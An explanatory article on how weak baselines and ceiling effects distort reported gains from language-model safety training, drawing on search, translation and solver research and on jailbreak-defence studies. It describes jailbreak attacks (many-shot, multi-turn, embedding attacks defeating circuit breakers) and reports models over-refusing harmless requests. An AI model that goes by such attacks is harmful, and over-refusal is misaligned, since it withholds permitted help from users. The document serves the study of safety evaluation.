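# Weak baselines and ceiling effects in reported safety-training gains

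## What are a baseline and a ceiling effect in a test of safety training?

Safety training is the part of a language model's training that teaches it not to give harmful outputs, such as working malware or instructions for making a poison. Researchers test a new technique by comparing how often a model gives such outputs with and without it. Suppose a technique reduces the rate of harmful outputs from 60% of test prompts to 10% in an undefended model, meaning one with no safety training or other protection. A company then adds the same technique to its production model, which has already completed all its training, including safety training, and is available to users. That model starts at 2%. The technique lowered the first model's rate by 50 percentage points, but it can lower the second's by at most 2, because a rate can't fall below zero.

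These figures are invented, but real models differ by about as much. A technique's baseline, or comparator, is the model or condition it has to beat. A weak baseline is one that performs worse than the best system already available, so it is easy to improve on. For a company deciding whether to add the technique to its production model, the undefended model is a weak baseline.

### The stages of training

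In pretraining, developers train a language model to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. The pretrained model continues almost any text fluently, including harmful text, and has no settled habit of answering questions or refusing them. All later training is called post-training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer trains the model on examples of requests with good replies, some of which can be refusals. Preference training uses pairs of replies to the same request and shifts the model towards the better one; direct preference optimization (DPO) is a common method. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own replies, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more frequent. The developer then releases the model, sometimes with filters that block certain prompts and replies.

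Outsiders can seldom see the model at each of these points. The Allen Institute for AI made an exception for its Olmo 3 family of models. It published the data and the intermediate models for every stage, from pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words and pieces of words) through SFT, DPO and RL (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*).

That openness let Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, put the same harmful requests to the 7-billion-parameter Olmo at each stage of training. On SORRY-Bench, a public set of harmful requests in 44 categories, the pretrained model gave harmful answers to 39.0%. The rate fell to 3.0% after SFT, rose to 5.3% after DPO and fell to 3.9% after RL. On a second public set, AILuminate, it fell from 35.4% to 4.8% after SFT, then rose to 9.8% over the later stages. On both sets, the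 whole drop came at the SFT stage, and the later stages reversed a small part of it. Some of the drop may come from the prompt format, because the pretrained model received its prompts as plain text to continue, while the later models received theirs in a chat layout.

A technique tested on the pretrained Olmo can therefore improve its SORRY-Bench score by at most 39 points, while one tested on the finished model can improve it by fewer than 4. The gap between the comparator's score and the best possible score is called headroom.

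Researchers choose comparison models from different points along this path. Some use a pretrained model, and others use a helpful-only model, which has been trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. Many use an instruction-tuned model, which has gone through SFT and perhaps later stages, with however much safety data its developer chose to include. Others use a production model, which has gone through all of its developer's training.

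Labels such as "post-trained" are a poor guide to how often a model answers harmfully. Latif and colleagues found harmful answers on 5.7% to 19.3% of the SORRY-Bench requests for three small instruction-tuned models that anyone can download, and on 3.4% to 5.5% for three commercial systems (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5). More training does not always lower the rate. One Olmo variant, RL-Zero General, went from pretraining to reinforcement learning without SFT or DPO, and it answered 55.7% of the requests harmfully, well above the rate for the pretrained model it came from. If a paper describes its comparator only as "post-trained", readers can't tell how much room there was for improvement.

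### From prompts to a rate

A safety test begins with a list of prompts that ask for harmful things. The model replies to each, and a grader (a person, a fixed rule or another model) decides whether the reply is harmful. For example, in the evaluations described in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI used prompts meant to draw out hate speech, self-harm advice and illicit advice. Classifiers and people sorted the replies, and OpenAI used the results to compare versions of the model during training.

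The harmful-output rate is the share of prompts on which the model gives an output the grader marks as harmful. GPT-5.5 gave 15 such outputs on the 440 SORRY-Bench prompts, a rate of 3.4%. When the prompts are adversarial, meaning designed to get past the model's training, researchers call this rate the attack success rate.

Latif and colleagues define such a rate as the fraction of responses judged unsafe for a given model, prompt set and evaluation protocol, and their figures show that changing the grader can change the rate considerably. GPT-5.5's 3.4% comes from a grader built on Claude Haiku 4.5. Under SORRY-Bench's own grader, which applies different rules, GPT-5.5's rate on the same prompts is 17.0%, which leaves five times as much room for improvement. The order of the models changes too. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a very small open model, looks worse than GPT-5.5 under the first grader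 (5.7%) and better under the second (13.1%).

The way a test counts replies also affects the result. The 2026 audit counted empty and blocked replies as safe, and these made up 17.6% of GPT-5.5's replies on AILuminate. Excluding them raises its rate of harmful replies from 2.5% to 3.0%. That half-point difference would be negligible for a model that starts at 60%, but it is a fifth of the 2.5 points by which GPT-5.5's rate could still fall. Grader error likewise matters more as harmful outputs become rare.

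A model that refuses everything scores zero on harmful output, so careful tests also measure over-refusal, the refusing of harmless requests. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, report that the released instruction-tuned version of Apertus-8B, an open Swiss model, had a harmful-output rate of 0.7% on one of their safety tests. The same model refused 82.6% of the prompts in OR-Bench, a set of requests that sound harmful but mostly are not, though they judged about a fifth of the set to be harmful. The 0.7% rate doesn't show how much the model was telling harmful requests from harmless ones and how much it was refusing nearly anything that looked suspicious.

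### Absolute and relative reduction

Let *p*₀ be the comparator's harmful-output rate and *p*₁ the rate with the technique added. The absolute reduction is *p*₀ − *p*₁, in percentage points. The relative reduction is (*p*₀ − *p*₁) / *p*₀, the absolute reduction as a share of the comparator's rate. For the undefended model in the opening case, the absolute reduction is 50 points and the relative reduction is 83%.

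For the production model, the absolute reduction cannot exceed 2 points, because *p*₀ is only 2% and a failure rate cannot fall below zero. The relative reduction can still be anything up to 100%. If the technique prevented the same 83% of failures there, the rate would fall from 2% to about 0.3%. That is about 17 fewer harmful outputs per thousand prompts, compared with 500 fewer on the undefended model.

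The 83% reduction may not carry over to the production model. That model's other training may already prevent the failures that the technique is good at preventing, in which case the relative reduction shrinks along with the absolute one. The bound at zero means that the absolute gain must be small, but it doesn't determine how small.

### Ceiling or floor

Zero harm can be the ceiling or the floor of a scale, depending on whether the score counts safe or unsafe answers. Latif and colleagues report the percentage of unsafe answers, so the best value is 0, at the bottom of the scale. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports the share of outputs that are not unsafe, so the best value is 1, at the top. A score of 0.995 on the second scale is the same result as a harmful-output rate of 0.5%. On either scale, "ceiling effect" can describe the loss of measurable differences when scores cluster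 near the best possible value.

In a safety test, a ceiling effect is a problem with the measurement. Pharmacologists use the phrase differently, for a painkiller that does no more good above a certain dose. A technique that prevented a third of GPT-5.5's 15 harmful answers out of 440 would leave 10, but chance alone could produce a difference of five. On a model with 240 failures, the same technique would prevent 80, a difference too large to put down to chance. The technique prevents the same share of failures in both cases, but the first model has too few for the test to detect the improvement reliably.

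When a whole field's best models reach this point on a test, the test is saturated. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) counts a test as saturated when the leading models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and approach the highest level any model has reached. Its saturation index is exp(−*R*²), where *R* is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the standard error of that gap. The index nears 1 when the gap is small relative to its standard error and falls towards 0 as the models separate. Of 60 widely used tests, 29 had an index of 0.7 or more.

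The index measures only how close the top models' scores are to each other, and scores can be close at 40% as well as at 99%. Akhtar and colleagues use "stagnation" for cases where the top models score alike but far from any ceiling, and admit that stagnation is often hard to distinguish from a ceiling effect. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, likewise treats the count of 29 as evidence that the top systems' scores are close together, without taking any particular raw score as the limit. The 60 tests also cover subjects such as knowledge, reasoning and coding, so they are indirect evidence about safety tests.

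OpenAI wrote that its recent models were close to perfect on its standard set of disallowed requests, and that the set was no longer useful for measuring incremental change. The company planned to stop publishing the results and built a harder set from conversations that resemble real use.

### Two problems that look alike

A weak baseline and a ceiling effect tend to appear together, when a technique that looked strong in a paper seems to do little for a production model. A weak baseline makes a gain look larger than it would be in use, while a ceiling effect can hide a real gain.

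One set of experiments contains both. Neuwinger and colleagues built a large multilingual dataset that pairs harmful prompts with refusals and harmless prompts with helpful answers, then trained Apertus-8B on it with SFT followed by DPO. They ran this training twice, starting once from the pretrained model and once from the released instruction-tuned model. In the results below, AyaRT consists of harmful prompts in several languages, PolyTox measures toxic text, and the HarmBench row uses a translated version of a well-known set of harmful requests. Lower scores are better on all three tests.

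| Test | Starting model | Before | After | Absolute reduction | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AyaRT | pretrained | 12.2 | 0.1 | 12.1 | 99% |
| AyaRT | instruction-tuned | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 86% |
| PolyTox | pretrained | 45.9 | 7.1 | 38.8 | 85% |
| PolyTox | instruction-tuned | 4.7 | 5.8 | −1.1 (a rise) | −23% |
| HarmBench, multilingual | instruction-tuned | 10.3 | 1.4 | 8.9 | 86% |

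The AyaRT rows repeat the opening case on a smaller scale. The training's gain is 12.1 points over the pretrained model but only 0.6 over the released model, and both comparisons end at the same 0.1%. The weak baseline is more misleading on PolyTox, where the training gains 38.8 points over the pretrained model but ends 1.1 points higher, and so slightly worse, than the released model. That rise may be noise, but the result still shows no gain over the model that people can already use.

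None of this makes the pretrained figures false. A developer building a model from scratch has good reason to look at them when deciding at what stage to bring in the safety data. They are misleading only if a reader takes them as a measure of what the technique would add to a finished model.

The training cut the released instruction-tuned model's failure rate from 10.3% to 1.4% on HarmBench, but only from 0.7% to 0.1% on AyaRT. The gain was larger on HarmBench, at 8.9 points compared with 0.6, mostly because the model had more failures left to fix on that test. A reader who saw only the AyaRT result might conclude that the training added almost nothing. The relative reduction is 86% on both tests, though the AyaRT rates are so small that rounding alone could shift that figure by several points. The HarmBench result may somewhat overstate the technique's benefit, because the test prompts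 were generated by the same process as the training data, although from different source prompts.

OpenAI's figures for two production models show a similar split. On one set of known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, its reasoning model o3 scored 0.985 and the newer gpt-5-thinking scored 0.995. OpenAI describes the two as generally on par on its jailbreak tests. The scores were further apart, at 0.829 and 0.921, on prompts from specialists with doctorates relevant to biosafety who were trying to extract weapons-related information. The rate of harmful outputs fell from 1.5% to 0.5% on the first set and from 17.1% to 7.9% on the second. However, the two sets cover different topics, and the newer model may simply have improved more on biology.

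OpenAI's open-weight models showed the same pattern. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that they scored within one or two points of o4-mini, another production model, on the standard set and tended to do significantly better than it on the harder one.

Testing on a production model is the obvious way to avoid a weak baseline, but the ceiling effect is worst on those models. If switching to one reduces the gain from 50 points to 1, there are two possible explanations. The model's earlier training may have left the technique little to do, or the prompts may miss the failures that the technique would have prevented. On AyaRT, the instruction-tuned Apertus looked like the first case, but finding the other 10% took a second set of prompts.

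## Have gains over weak baselines held up against strong ones in other fields?

Search-engine researchers ran into the weak-baseline problem earlier. By 2009, their conferences had published a decade of papers reporting improvements over earlier systems. In *Improvements that don't add up*, Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues (2009) checked whether search had steadily improved over that time. They collected the scores that papers at two leading conferences had reported on shared test collections, which are fixed sets of documents and queries with judgements of which documents are relevant to each query. The collections came from TREC, an annual contest for search systems, so the papers' scores could be compared with the contestants' scores.

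In a shorter workshop paper, *Relative Significance is Insufficient*, the same researchers counted 108 such papers from 1998 to 2008. Scores on the standard search task showed no upward trend, and many of the results published in 2008 were below the median of a decade earlier. On one collection, Terrier, a free search system, had a mean average precision of 0.248. This measure runs from 0 to 1 and rises as relevant documents move up the ranking. Only four results published after Terrier's release in 2005 had beaten that score, so papers were reporting improvements for systems that performed worse than freely available software.

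Scores did keep rising on one task, finding the key web pages on a topic. Kharazmi, Scholer and colleagues (2016) also found, in *Examining Additivity and Weak Baselines*, that the survey's best-known graphs were easy to misread because they showed results for short queries beside contest records that mostly came from longer ones. When they re-plotted the results for short queries alone, published systems had beaten the contest record more than once on every collection, and most of the systems had beaten it on two collections. Weak baselines were common, but the claim that search had stopped improving was too strong.

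### Adding a technique to a strong system

A survey can show that baselines were weak, but testing whether gains hold up against strong ones requires adding the technique to a strong system and measuring again. Gains are additive if a technique still produces them when other techniques are already in use. Armstrong and colleagues tested this by switching standard techniques on and off in one search engine. The techniques included stemming, which matches different forms of a word, and query expansion, which adds related words to a query. According to Kharazmi and colleagues, the gains were additive on average, but how much any one technique helped depended on which others were on.

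Kharazmi and colleagues ran a larger test and got a worse result. They took 71 systems from the TREC contests of 2009 to 2011 and applied nine variants of diversification, which reorders search results to cover different aspects of a query. By starting score, 19 of the systems were weak, 42 medium and 10 strong. The most successful variant significantly improved 18 of the weak systems, 29 of the medium ones and 3 of the strong ones. That variant used the contest's own list of subtopics for each query, which a real search engine wouldn't have. None of the six variants without that list improved any strong system. Five of the six made at least some strong systems significantly worse, and one did so to eight of the ten. Published results for another 30 systems, which searched short social-media posts, showed a similar pattern.

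A ceiling effect doesn't explain the missing gains, because the strong systems' results could still have been more diverse. Kharazmi and colleagues used the answer key to put each system's top 100 results in the best possible order. These ideal rankings scored on average 24% higher than the diversified ones, and both strong and weak systems had room to improve. With only ten strong systems the percentages are rough, but the difference between 18 in 19 and 3 in 10 is hard to attribute to chance.

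By then, search researchers were using neural networks, and Lin (2018) complained in an opinion piece, *The Neural Hype and Comparisons Against Weak Baselines*, that they were still comparing new methods against weak baselines. Yang, Lu and colleagues (2019), including Lin, tested this complaint in *Critically Examining the "Neural Hype"*. They found 109 papers with usable scores on a TREC collection from 2004. A third of these papers used a baseline that scored below the median entry in the original contest. In 60%, the best result scored below a standard query-expansion method with default settings.

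Yang and colleagues then took a strong version of that method and had five neural models reorder its results, blending each model's scores with the original ones. The baseline scored 0.3033. With four of the models, the result was between 0.2995 and 0.3051, not significantly different from the baseline. The fifth, DRMM, reached 0.3152, a significant improvement (p = 0.0032) that remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. DRMM's original paper had reported a rise from 0.255 to 0.279. The gain over the strong baseline was about half as large, 0.012 compared with 0.024, but the comparison is approximate because the two figures come from different implementations.

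Yang and colleagues acknowledge that one collection and one software package are a narrow basis for judging neural search. They also suggest that their small training set may not have been enough for models that match meanings as well as words. They mention a 2017 study by Akcay and colleagues that found additive gains from diversification after better tuning. Diversification techniques had done badly in Kharazmi and colleagues' test, so careless tuning can make a technique look less additive than it is.

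### Four translation techniques on plain and strong systems

Denkowski and Neubig (2017), in *Stronger Baselines for Trustable Results in Neural Machine Translation*, applied the same techniques to translation systems of increasing strength. They started with a plain neural system of the kind that research papers often used as a baseline. They then improved its training schedule, split rare words into smaller pieces, and averaged the predictions of three separately trained models (an ensemble). Together these steps raised the BLEU score (overlap with a human translation, on a scale from 0 to 100) from 33.2 to 37.3 for English to French and from 20.2 to 25.5 for Czech to English.

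At each stage they tried four published techniques. Dropout switches off random parts of the network during training to stop it memorising the data. Lexicon bias nudges the system towards entries in a bilingual word list. Pre-translation supplies a draft from an older kind of translation system, and bootstrapping adds matching phrases from the training data as extra examples. The table shows the change in BLEU from adding each technique.

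| Technique | Languages | Plain system | Better training and word pieces | Those plus ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | English–French | +0.7 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Dropout | Czech–English | +0.5 | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| Lexicon bias | English–French | +0.6 | 0.0 | −0.2 |
| Lexicon bias | Czech–English | +0.5 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Pre-translation | English–French | +0.3 | +0.1 | −0.7 |
| Pre-translation | Czech–English | +1.0 | +0.8 | +0.3 |
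| Bootstrapping | English–French | +0.5 | +0.4 | +0.1 |
| Bootstrapping | Czech–English | +0.5 | +0.6 | +0.7 |

(For pre-translation, the "plain" system already used word pieces, because Denkowski and Neubig didn't run it on whole words.)

A paper that tested only the plain system could have reported a gain for any of the four techniques. The average gain fell from about 0.5 on the plain system to −0.2 on the strongest for English to French, and from 0.6 to 0.3 for Czech to English. Only bootstrapping still helped the strongest system in both language pairs, and "barely so", according to Denkowski and Neubig. On Czech to English, however, dropout and bootstrapping helped the strongest system slightly more than the plain one.

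Denkowski and Neubig attribute the losses to both redundancy and incompatibility between techniques. Lexicon bias and pre-translation mainly help with rare words, which the stronger systems already handled better because they used word pieces. Pre-translation also made the three models in the ensemble produce more similar translations, which reduces the benefit of combining them. Dropout protects against overfitting on small data sets, which may be why it still helped on Czech to English, which had about half as many training sentences. Bootstrapping changes only the training data, and a better-trained system can make more use of the extra examples.

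Both data sets were small by the standards of the time, and each ensemble score comes from a single combination of three models, so differences of 0.1 or 0.2 could easily be noise. The fall from +0.3 to −0.7 for pre-translation is less likely to be noise.

### Baselines that researchers ran or measured badly

Denkowski and Neubig's plain system worked as intended but was out of date. A baseline can also be weak because researchers set it up badly. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, found that this was widespread in work on fluid flow. Standard numerical methods take a long time to solve the equations that describe moving fluids, so many researchers have trained neural networks to approximate the solutions faster.

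A standard solver can also run faster if the user accepts a less accurate answer. A fair comparison therefore holds either accuracy or running time equal, and it uses a standard method that is efficient for the problem. McGreivy and Hakim found 82 papers that compared the speed of a machine-learning solver with that of a standard one, and 76 of them claimed that machine learning did better. Sixty of those 76 (79%) broke at least one of the two rules for a fair comparison. The 14 that appeared to follow both tended to report smaller gains.

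They also repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, and in seven the standard solver beat machine learning. A reported 12-fold speed-up became a slowdown of between 35 and 500 times. Machine learning kept a smaller advantage in the other three. In two of those, a speed-up of about 1,000 times fell to 7 times. The ten were mostly highly cited papers on simpler problems, so seven in ten is not an estimate for the whole field. The 79% comes from the full review, but it depends on the two researchers' judgement of what counts as an efficient method.

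Selective reporting also seems to have made the literature look better. McGreivy and Hakim sampled 60 papers on another machine-learning method, which researchers already knew was slower than standard solvers. Only 5 of these gave the speed comparison in the abstract, compared with 61 of the 76 papers that claimed to beat standard solvers. They acknowledge that this difference is evidence of reporting bias but not proof.

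A similar problem has appeared in research that uses reinforcement learning to improve language models' mathematical reasoning. In 2025 Chandak, Goel and Prabhu re-examined seven widely shared papers and found that most gave the starting model a much lower score than its developer or independent evaluators had. One paper reported that training on random rewards raised a model's score by 21.4 points, from about 49%, on a set of 500 maths problems. An independent evaluation had scored the same starting model at 64.3%, which would reduce the gain to roughly 6 points. However, Chandak and colleagues compared published scores without rerunning the models, and better test settings might have raised the trained model's score too. Their analysis therefore leaves the size of the gains unknown and does not show that there were none.

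*SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) goes further by reporting corrected training runs. Many papers had claimed that blending supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning works better than doing one after the other. Their baseline had two software bugs, one of which silently discarded part of the data in each training update. With the bugs fixed, the ordinary sequence beat all the blended methods on maths tests, even with 50 rounds of reinforcement learning instead of 500.

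### Do high starting scores predict small gains?

Ailuro, Markov and colleagues (2026), in *More with Less*, trained a general vision-language model on satellite and aerial images and compared its gains across seven kinds of task. They measured each gain as a share of the room left for improvement, so a high starting score did not by itself make the gain small. The model still tended to gain less on tasks where it started with a higher score, with a Spearman correlation of −0.71 (−1 would mean that one ranking exactly reversed the other).

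This is weak evidence. With seven kinds of task, chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong about 9% of the time (p = 0.088). Across 12 individual tests the correlation was −0.56 (p = 0.059), which also misses the usual 5% threshold. The tasks shared training data, and those with low starting scores also tended to have more varied data, which could have produced the larger gains. All the models came from one family. The gain is also calculated from the starting score, so any error in measuring that score pushes the correlation in the negative direction.

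More importantly, Ailuro and colleagues compared different tasks rather than weak and strong models on the same task. Finding objects in an image and writing a caption for it differ in much more than their starting scores. A smaller model given the same training gained slightly less than the larger one, when it should have gained more if weaker models always have more to gain.

### Why harmful-output rates may behave differently

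The search and translation experiments give good reason to doubt that a gain over a weak baseline will carry over to a strong one. But readers can't use them to estimate how much a safety paper's gain would shrink, because results varied even among four translation techniques, from a clear loss against the strong baseline to a slightly larger gain than over the weak one.

The scales also differ in how much room they leave for improvement. Search systems could still improve when the gains disappeared, the best translation scores were far below 100, and a solver's speed has no obvious upper limit. The shrinkage in those fields therefore reflects the techniques or how researchers ran the comparison. A production model's harmful-output rate is already close to zero, so a small gain in points is weaker evidence of overlap there than in translation.

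Test sets also play different roles in translation and safety research. Translation researchers test on sentences that resemble the text people want translated, so a technique that doesn't raise the average score probably adds little in use. Attackers, however, look for whatever prompts still work. A defence that stops one rare kind of attack might barely change the average on a fixed list of prompts but still be worth having if attackers go on to use that kind.

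Some safety results resemble the translation ones. Neuwinger and colleagues, for example, reported a slight loss on one test and a large gain on another for the released Apertus model. Researchers have to run a given defence on models with different amounts of tuning to learn which of these outcomes is typical of it.

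## What happens when one defence is tested on weakly and strongly tuned models?

Several research groups have added one defence to two or more models and run the same attacks on all of them. Here, a weakly tuned model is one that often gives harmful outputs without the defence, and a strongly tuned model is one that seldom does. In two well-known tests from 2024, the defence prevented about the same share of failures, on average, on both kinds of model. Several later tests gave different results, as did some individual attacks within the early ones.

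### The same share of failures, but fewer points

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, introduced a technique that changes how a model processes harmful text internally. At each layer of its network, a language model turns the text so far into a long list of numbers, called a representation. Zou and colleagues trained a copy of the model on two kinds of text. On harmful answers, the training pushes the copy's representation *h* away from the original model's representation *h*₀. On harmless conversations, it keeps the copy's representation *r* close to the original *r*₀. The training minimises

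*c*₁ · max(0, cos(*h*, *h*₀)) + *c*₂ · ‖*r* − *r*₀‖

The cosine measures how closely two representations point in the same direction, and it is zero when they are at right angles. The weight *c*₁ falls during training while *c*₂ rises. The training is meant to make the model break off into a refusal or nonsense once it starts a harmful answer, whatever the prompt.

Circuit breakers were tested on two open models, with plain harmful requests and under nine attacks. Before the training, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v2 answered 57.8% of the plain requests and Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered 12.4%. Averaged over all ten conditions, circuit breakers cut Mistral's rate from 76.7% to 9.8% and Llama-3's from 38.1% to 3.8%. The absolute reduction on Llama-3 was about half as large (34.3 points, compared with 66.9), but the relative reduction was similar, at 90% on Llama-3 and 87% on Mistral.

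Zou and colleagues trained the two models slightly differently. Llama-3 already tended to refuse, so they added extra refusals to its harmless set to preserve that tendency. Over-refusal on a set of ordinary user prompts rose from 2.0% to 3.4% on Mistral and from 2.2% to 6.2% on Llama-3. The strongly tuned model therefore had a larger increase in refusals of harmless requests, even though it gained less from the defence.

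Later work weakened part of this result. One of the ten conditions was an input-embedding attack, which needs full access to the model's internals, so outsiders can't run it on a production model that keeps them private. Zou and colleagues reported that it succeeded on 15.7% of prompts against the protected Mistral and 9.6% against the protected Llama-3. Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, made a few simple changes to the attack and reached 100% success against circuit-breaker models. Schwinn grants that the finding may not carry over easily to ordinary misuse, but it does affect the averages. If the improved attack always succeeded on both models, with and without circuit breakers, the average relative reduction would fall to about 77% on Mistral and 68% on Llama-3. The drop is larger on Llama-3 because the attack accounts for a larger share of its failures.

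In *SafeDecoding*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) combined a small amount of training with a change in how the model picks its words. They fine-tuned a copy of the model, the "expert", on refusals of 36 harmful requests. SafeDecoding scores each possible next token as *p* + 3(*p*′ − *p*), where *p* is the original model's probability for that token and *p*′ is the expert's. A token gets a large boost if the expert gives it a higher probability than the original does. SafeDecoding does this only for the first two tokens of the reply, because attacks usually work by getting the model to open with agreement.

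SafeDecoding was tested on Vicuna-7B, which is weakly tuned, and Llama-2-7B-chat, which is strongly tuned. Over six attacks, it cut the average attack success rate from 83.2% to 3.7% on Vicuna and from 10.3% to 0.7% on Llama-2. The relative reductions, 96% and 94%, are almost equal, but the Llama-2 figure rests on little evidence. Two of the six attacks never succeeded on the unprotected Llama-2, and the grader counted every reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success for the attacker. Under one attack, Llama-2's rate fell from 18% to 4%, while GPT-4's rating of how harmful the replies were, on a scale from 1 (no harm) to 5, fell only from 1.18 to 1.14. Most of the "successes" that SafeDecoding prevented in that test must have been close to harmless.

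A year later, Zhao, Ke and Huang (2025), in *Unraveling LLM Jailbreaks Through Safety Knowledge Neurons*, tested a narrower kind of training on the same two models. They recorded which neurons contributed most while the model read harmful requests, kept the top 3%, and discarded any that were also important for harmless requests. They then fine-tuned only the remaining neurons and the weights that activate them, using 300 harmful requests paired with refusals. The average attack success rate over four attacks fell from 65.5% to 4.5% on Vicuna and from 20.0% to 0.5% on Llama-2, relative reductions of 93% and 98%. Almost all of the Llama-2 gain came from one attack, which had succeeded on 69 of 100 prompts before training, while the other three together had succeeded on 11 of 300.

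Zhao and colleagues also retested SafeDecoding, with worse results. It reduced the average attack success rate to about 15% on Vicuna and 1% on Llama-2. This time the relative reduction was larger on the strongly tuned model (94%, compared with 77% on Vicuna). One attack still succeeded on 40% of prompts against the protected Vicuna. The loss of usefulness was also larger. Xu and colleagues had found that scores on a test of general helpfulness fell by only 1% on Vicuna and 5% on Llama-2. In the retest, a grader compared each model's answers to harmless prompts with those of an older OpenAI model. SafeDecoding cut Vicuna's win rate from 61.5% to 44.3% and Llama-2's from 58.6% to 36.2%.

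### When the relative gain shrinks too

Consistency training takes requests that a model refuses when asked plainly but answers when they come inside a jailbreak, and teaches the model to treat both versions alike. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) tried a form of it that works on attention, the part of the network that determines how much the model draws on each earlier word. They trained five open models and tested each on 100 prompts from each of three sets of harmful requests.

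The higher a model's initial rate of harmful answers, the better the defence worked. Averaged over the three sets, Gemma-3-4B started at 41.7% and improved by 23.3 points, Gemma-3-27B started at 37.3% and improved by 15.7, and Llama-3.1-8B started at 28.3% and improved by 3.3. Qwen3-8B started at 24.3% and did not improve. Qwen3-4B, initially the safest of the five, became nearly six times as likely to give a harmful answer, with its rate rising from 4.3% to 24.7%.

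Gautam and colleagues note that Qwen3-4B had little headroom, which explains why its rate couldn't fall much but not why it rose. The rise may be due to the small amount of training data. Qwen3-4B had so few failures of the right kind that only 65 of 400 candidate prompts were usable, compared with 175 for Gemma-3-4B, yet both models were trained for 500 steps. Repeating so few prompts that often may have damaged the refusals Qwen3-4B already had. The rise doesn't show in the average over all five models. On ClearHarm, one of the three sets, that average fell from 35% to 27%, which looks like a modest success.

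Xu and colleagues found a milder case among the older defences they used for comparison. One of these, retokenization, splits a prompt's words into unusual pieces before the model processes them. It lowered Vicuna's average rate over the six attacks from 83% to 70% but raised Llama-2's from 10% to 13%.

Even with the same models and data, the technique can also affect how much the relative gain differs between models. Zou and colleagues used their circuit-breaker data to build a monitor that reads the model's representations and stops the reply if they look harmful. On plain harmful requests, the better of two versions prevented 78% of Mistral's failures but only 53% of Llama-3's, while circuit breakers prevented about nine in ten on both models. Under attack, the monitor's gap between the two models nearly disappeared. Over five conditions, its average relative reductions were 82% for Mistral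 and 79% for Llama-3.

A defence from 2026 had a much smaller relative gain on commercial models than on small open ones, though only under many-shot attacks, which use very long prompts. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) designed it against these attacks in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*. The defence involves no training. It appends the same short example, a harmful request followed by a refusal, to the end of every input, so the model reads it just before replying. Under two many-shot attacks, it prevented 94% of failures on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 91% on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, both small open models, but 56% on GPT-4o and 60% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The open models started with failure rates of 76% and 44%, the two commercial models started at about 10%, and all four ended at around 4%. The remaining failures could be ones that this defence cannot prevent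 on any model, or they could be grading mistakes.

### When neither gain shrinks

Chen and colleagues also used two attacks that spread a harmful request over several turns. GPT-4o was not strongly tuned against these. Its average rate was 82.9%, higher than that of either small open model, and the single demonstration reduced it to zero. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate fell from 69.5% to zero. The largest absolute gain on these attacks therefore came on a production model. All sixteen results, across four models, two attacks and two prompt sets, were exactly 0.0%, which is unusual enough that another group needs to repeat the test. Over-refusal hardly changed, but the figures cover only the two open models.

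Results for circuit breakers show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Like the released Apertus model, Llama-3 had far more failures left to fix on some tests than on others. It resisted most of the attacks that worked on Mistral, but an attack that manipulates the model's internal representations succeeded on 91.2% of prompts. Circuit breakers cut that rate to 8.7%, a fall of 82.5 points, compared with 67.5 points on Mistral.

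The most direct evidence on training a production model comes from Google DeepMind's *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025), which applied consistency training to four open Gemma models and to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The version that worked best against jailbreaks trained the model to answer a jailbroken request with the same refusal it had given to the plain request. On jailbroken ClearHarm prompts, Gemini 2.5 Flash's jailbreak success rate fell from 67.8% to 2.9%, a relative reduction of 96%. Google's earlier safety training had left plenty of room for improvement on this test.

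Two features of the experiment help to explain the large gain. First, the training examples were all requests that the model refused when asked plainly but answered when jailbroken, so the training targeted failures that earlier training had missed. Second, the trained model over-refused, answering only 75.5% of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. A gentler version, which trains the model's representations instead of its replies, answered 88.3% of these prompts, but its average attack success rate over two test sets was 38.1%, compared with 5.7% for the stronger version. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless requests to the training data would reduce the over-refusal, but they did not test this.

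Gautam and colleagues had less success with the technique. They also trained models on their own refusals, but the average rate rose slightly on four of their five models, including Gemma-3-4B and Gemma-3-27B. Irpan and colleagues had reported significant improvements on those two Gemma models. The two groups used different training data and test prompts, and Irpan and colleagues searched for the best learning rate for each model. Choices like these were enough to eliminate a clear gain, even with the same technique and starting models.

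Defences that work through the prompt can even do better on a strongly tuned model. In-context defence puts examples of refusals before the user's request. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, it lowered the success rate of one attack from 95% to 92% on Vicuna and from 69% to 0% on Llama-2. A few examples may be enough to trigger a tendency to refuse that Llama-2 already had and Vicuna mostly lacked. However, Llama-2's win rate in harmless comparisons fell from 58.6% to 15.7%, so the defended model was a much worse assistant. The pattern also does not extend to the commercial models. Across all the attacks Chen and colleagues ran, in-context defence prevented 13% of failures on Llama-3.1-8B and 2% on GPT-4o.

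### The averages side by side

The table gives each model's average attack success rate over all the attacks or prompt sets in a test, except for Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose figures are for ClearHarm alone. MUSE, which Chen and colleagues ran for comparison, is a training method for multi-turn conversations. Rates are percentages, and absolute reductions are in percentage points. The reductions are calculated from unrounded rates.

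| Technique | Model | Rate without | Rate with | Absolute reduction | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
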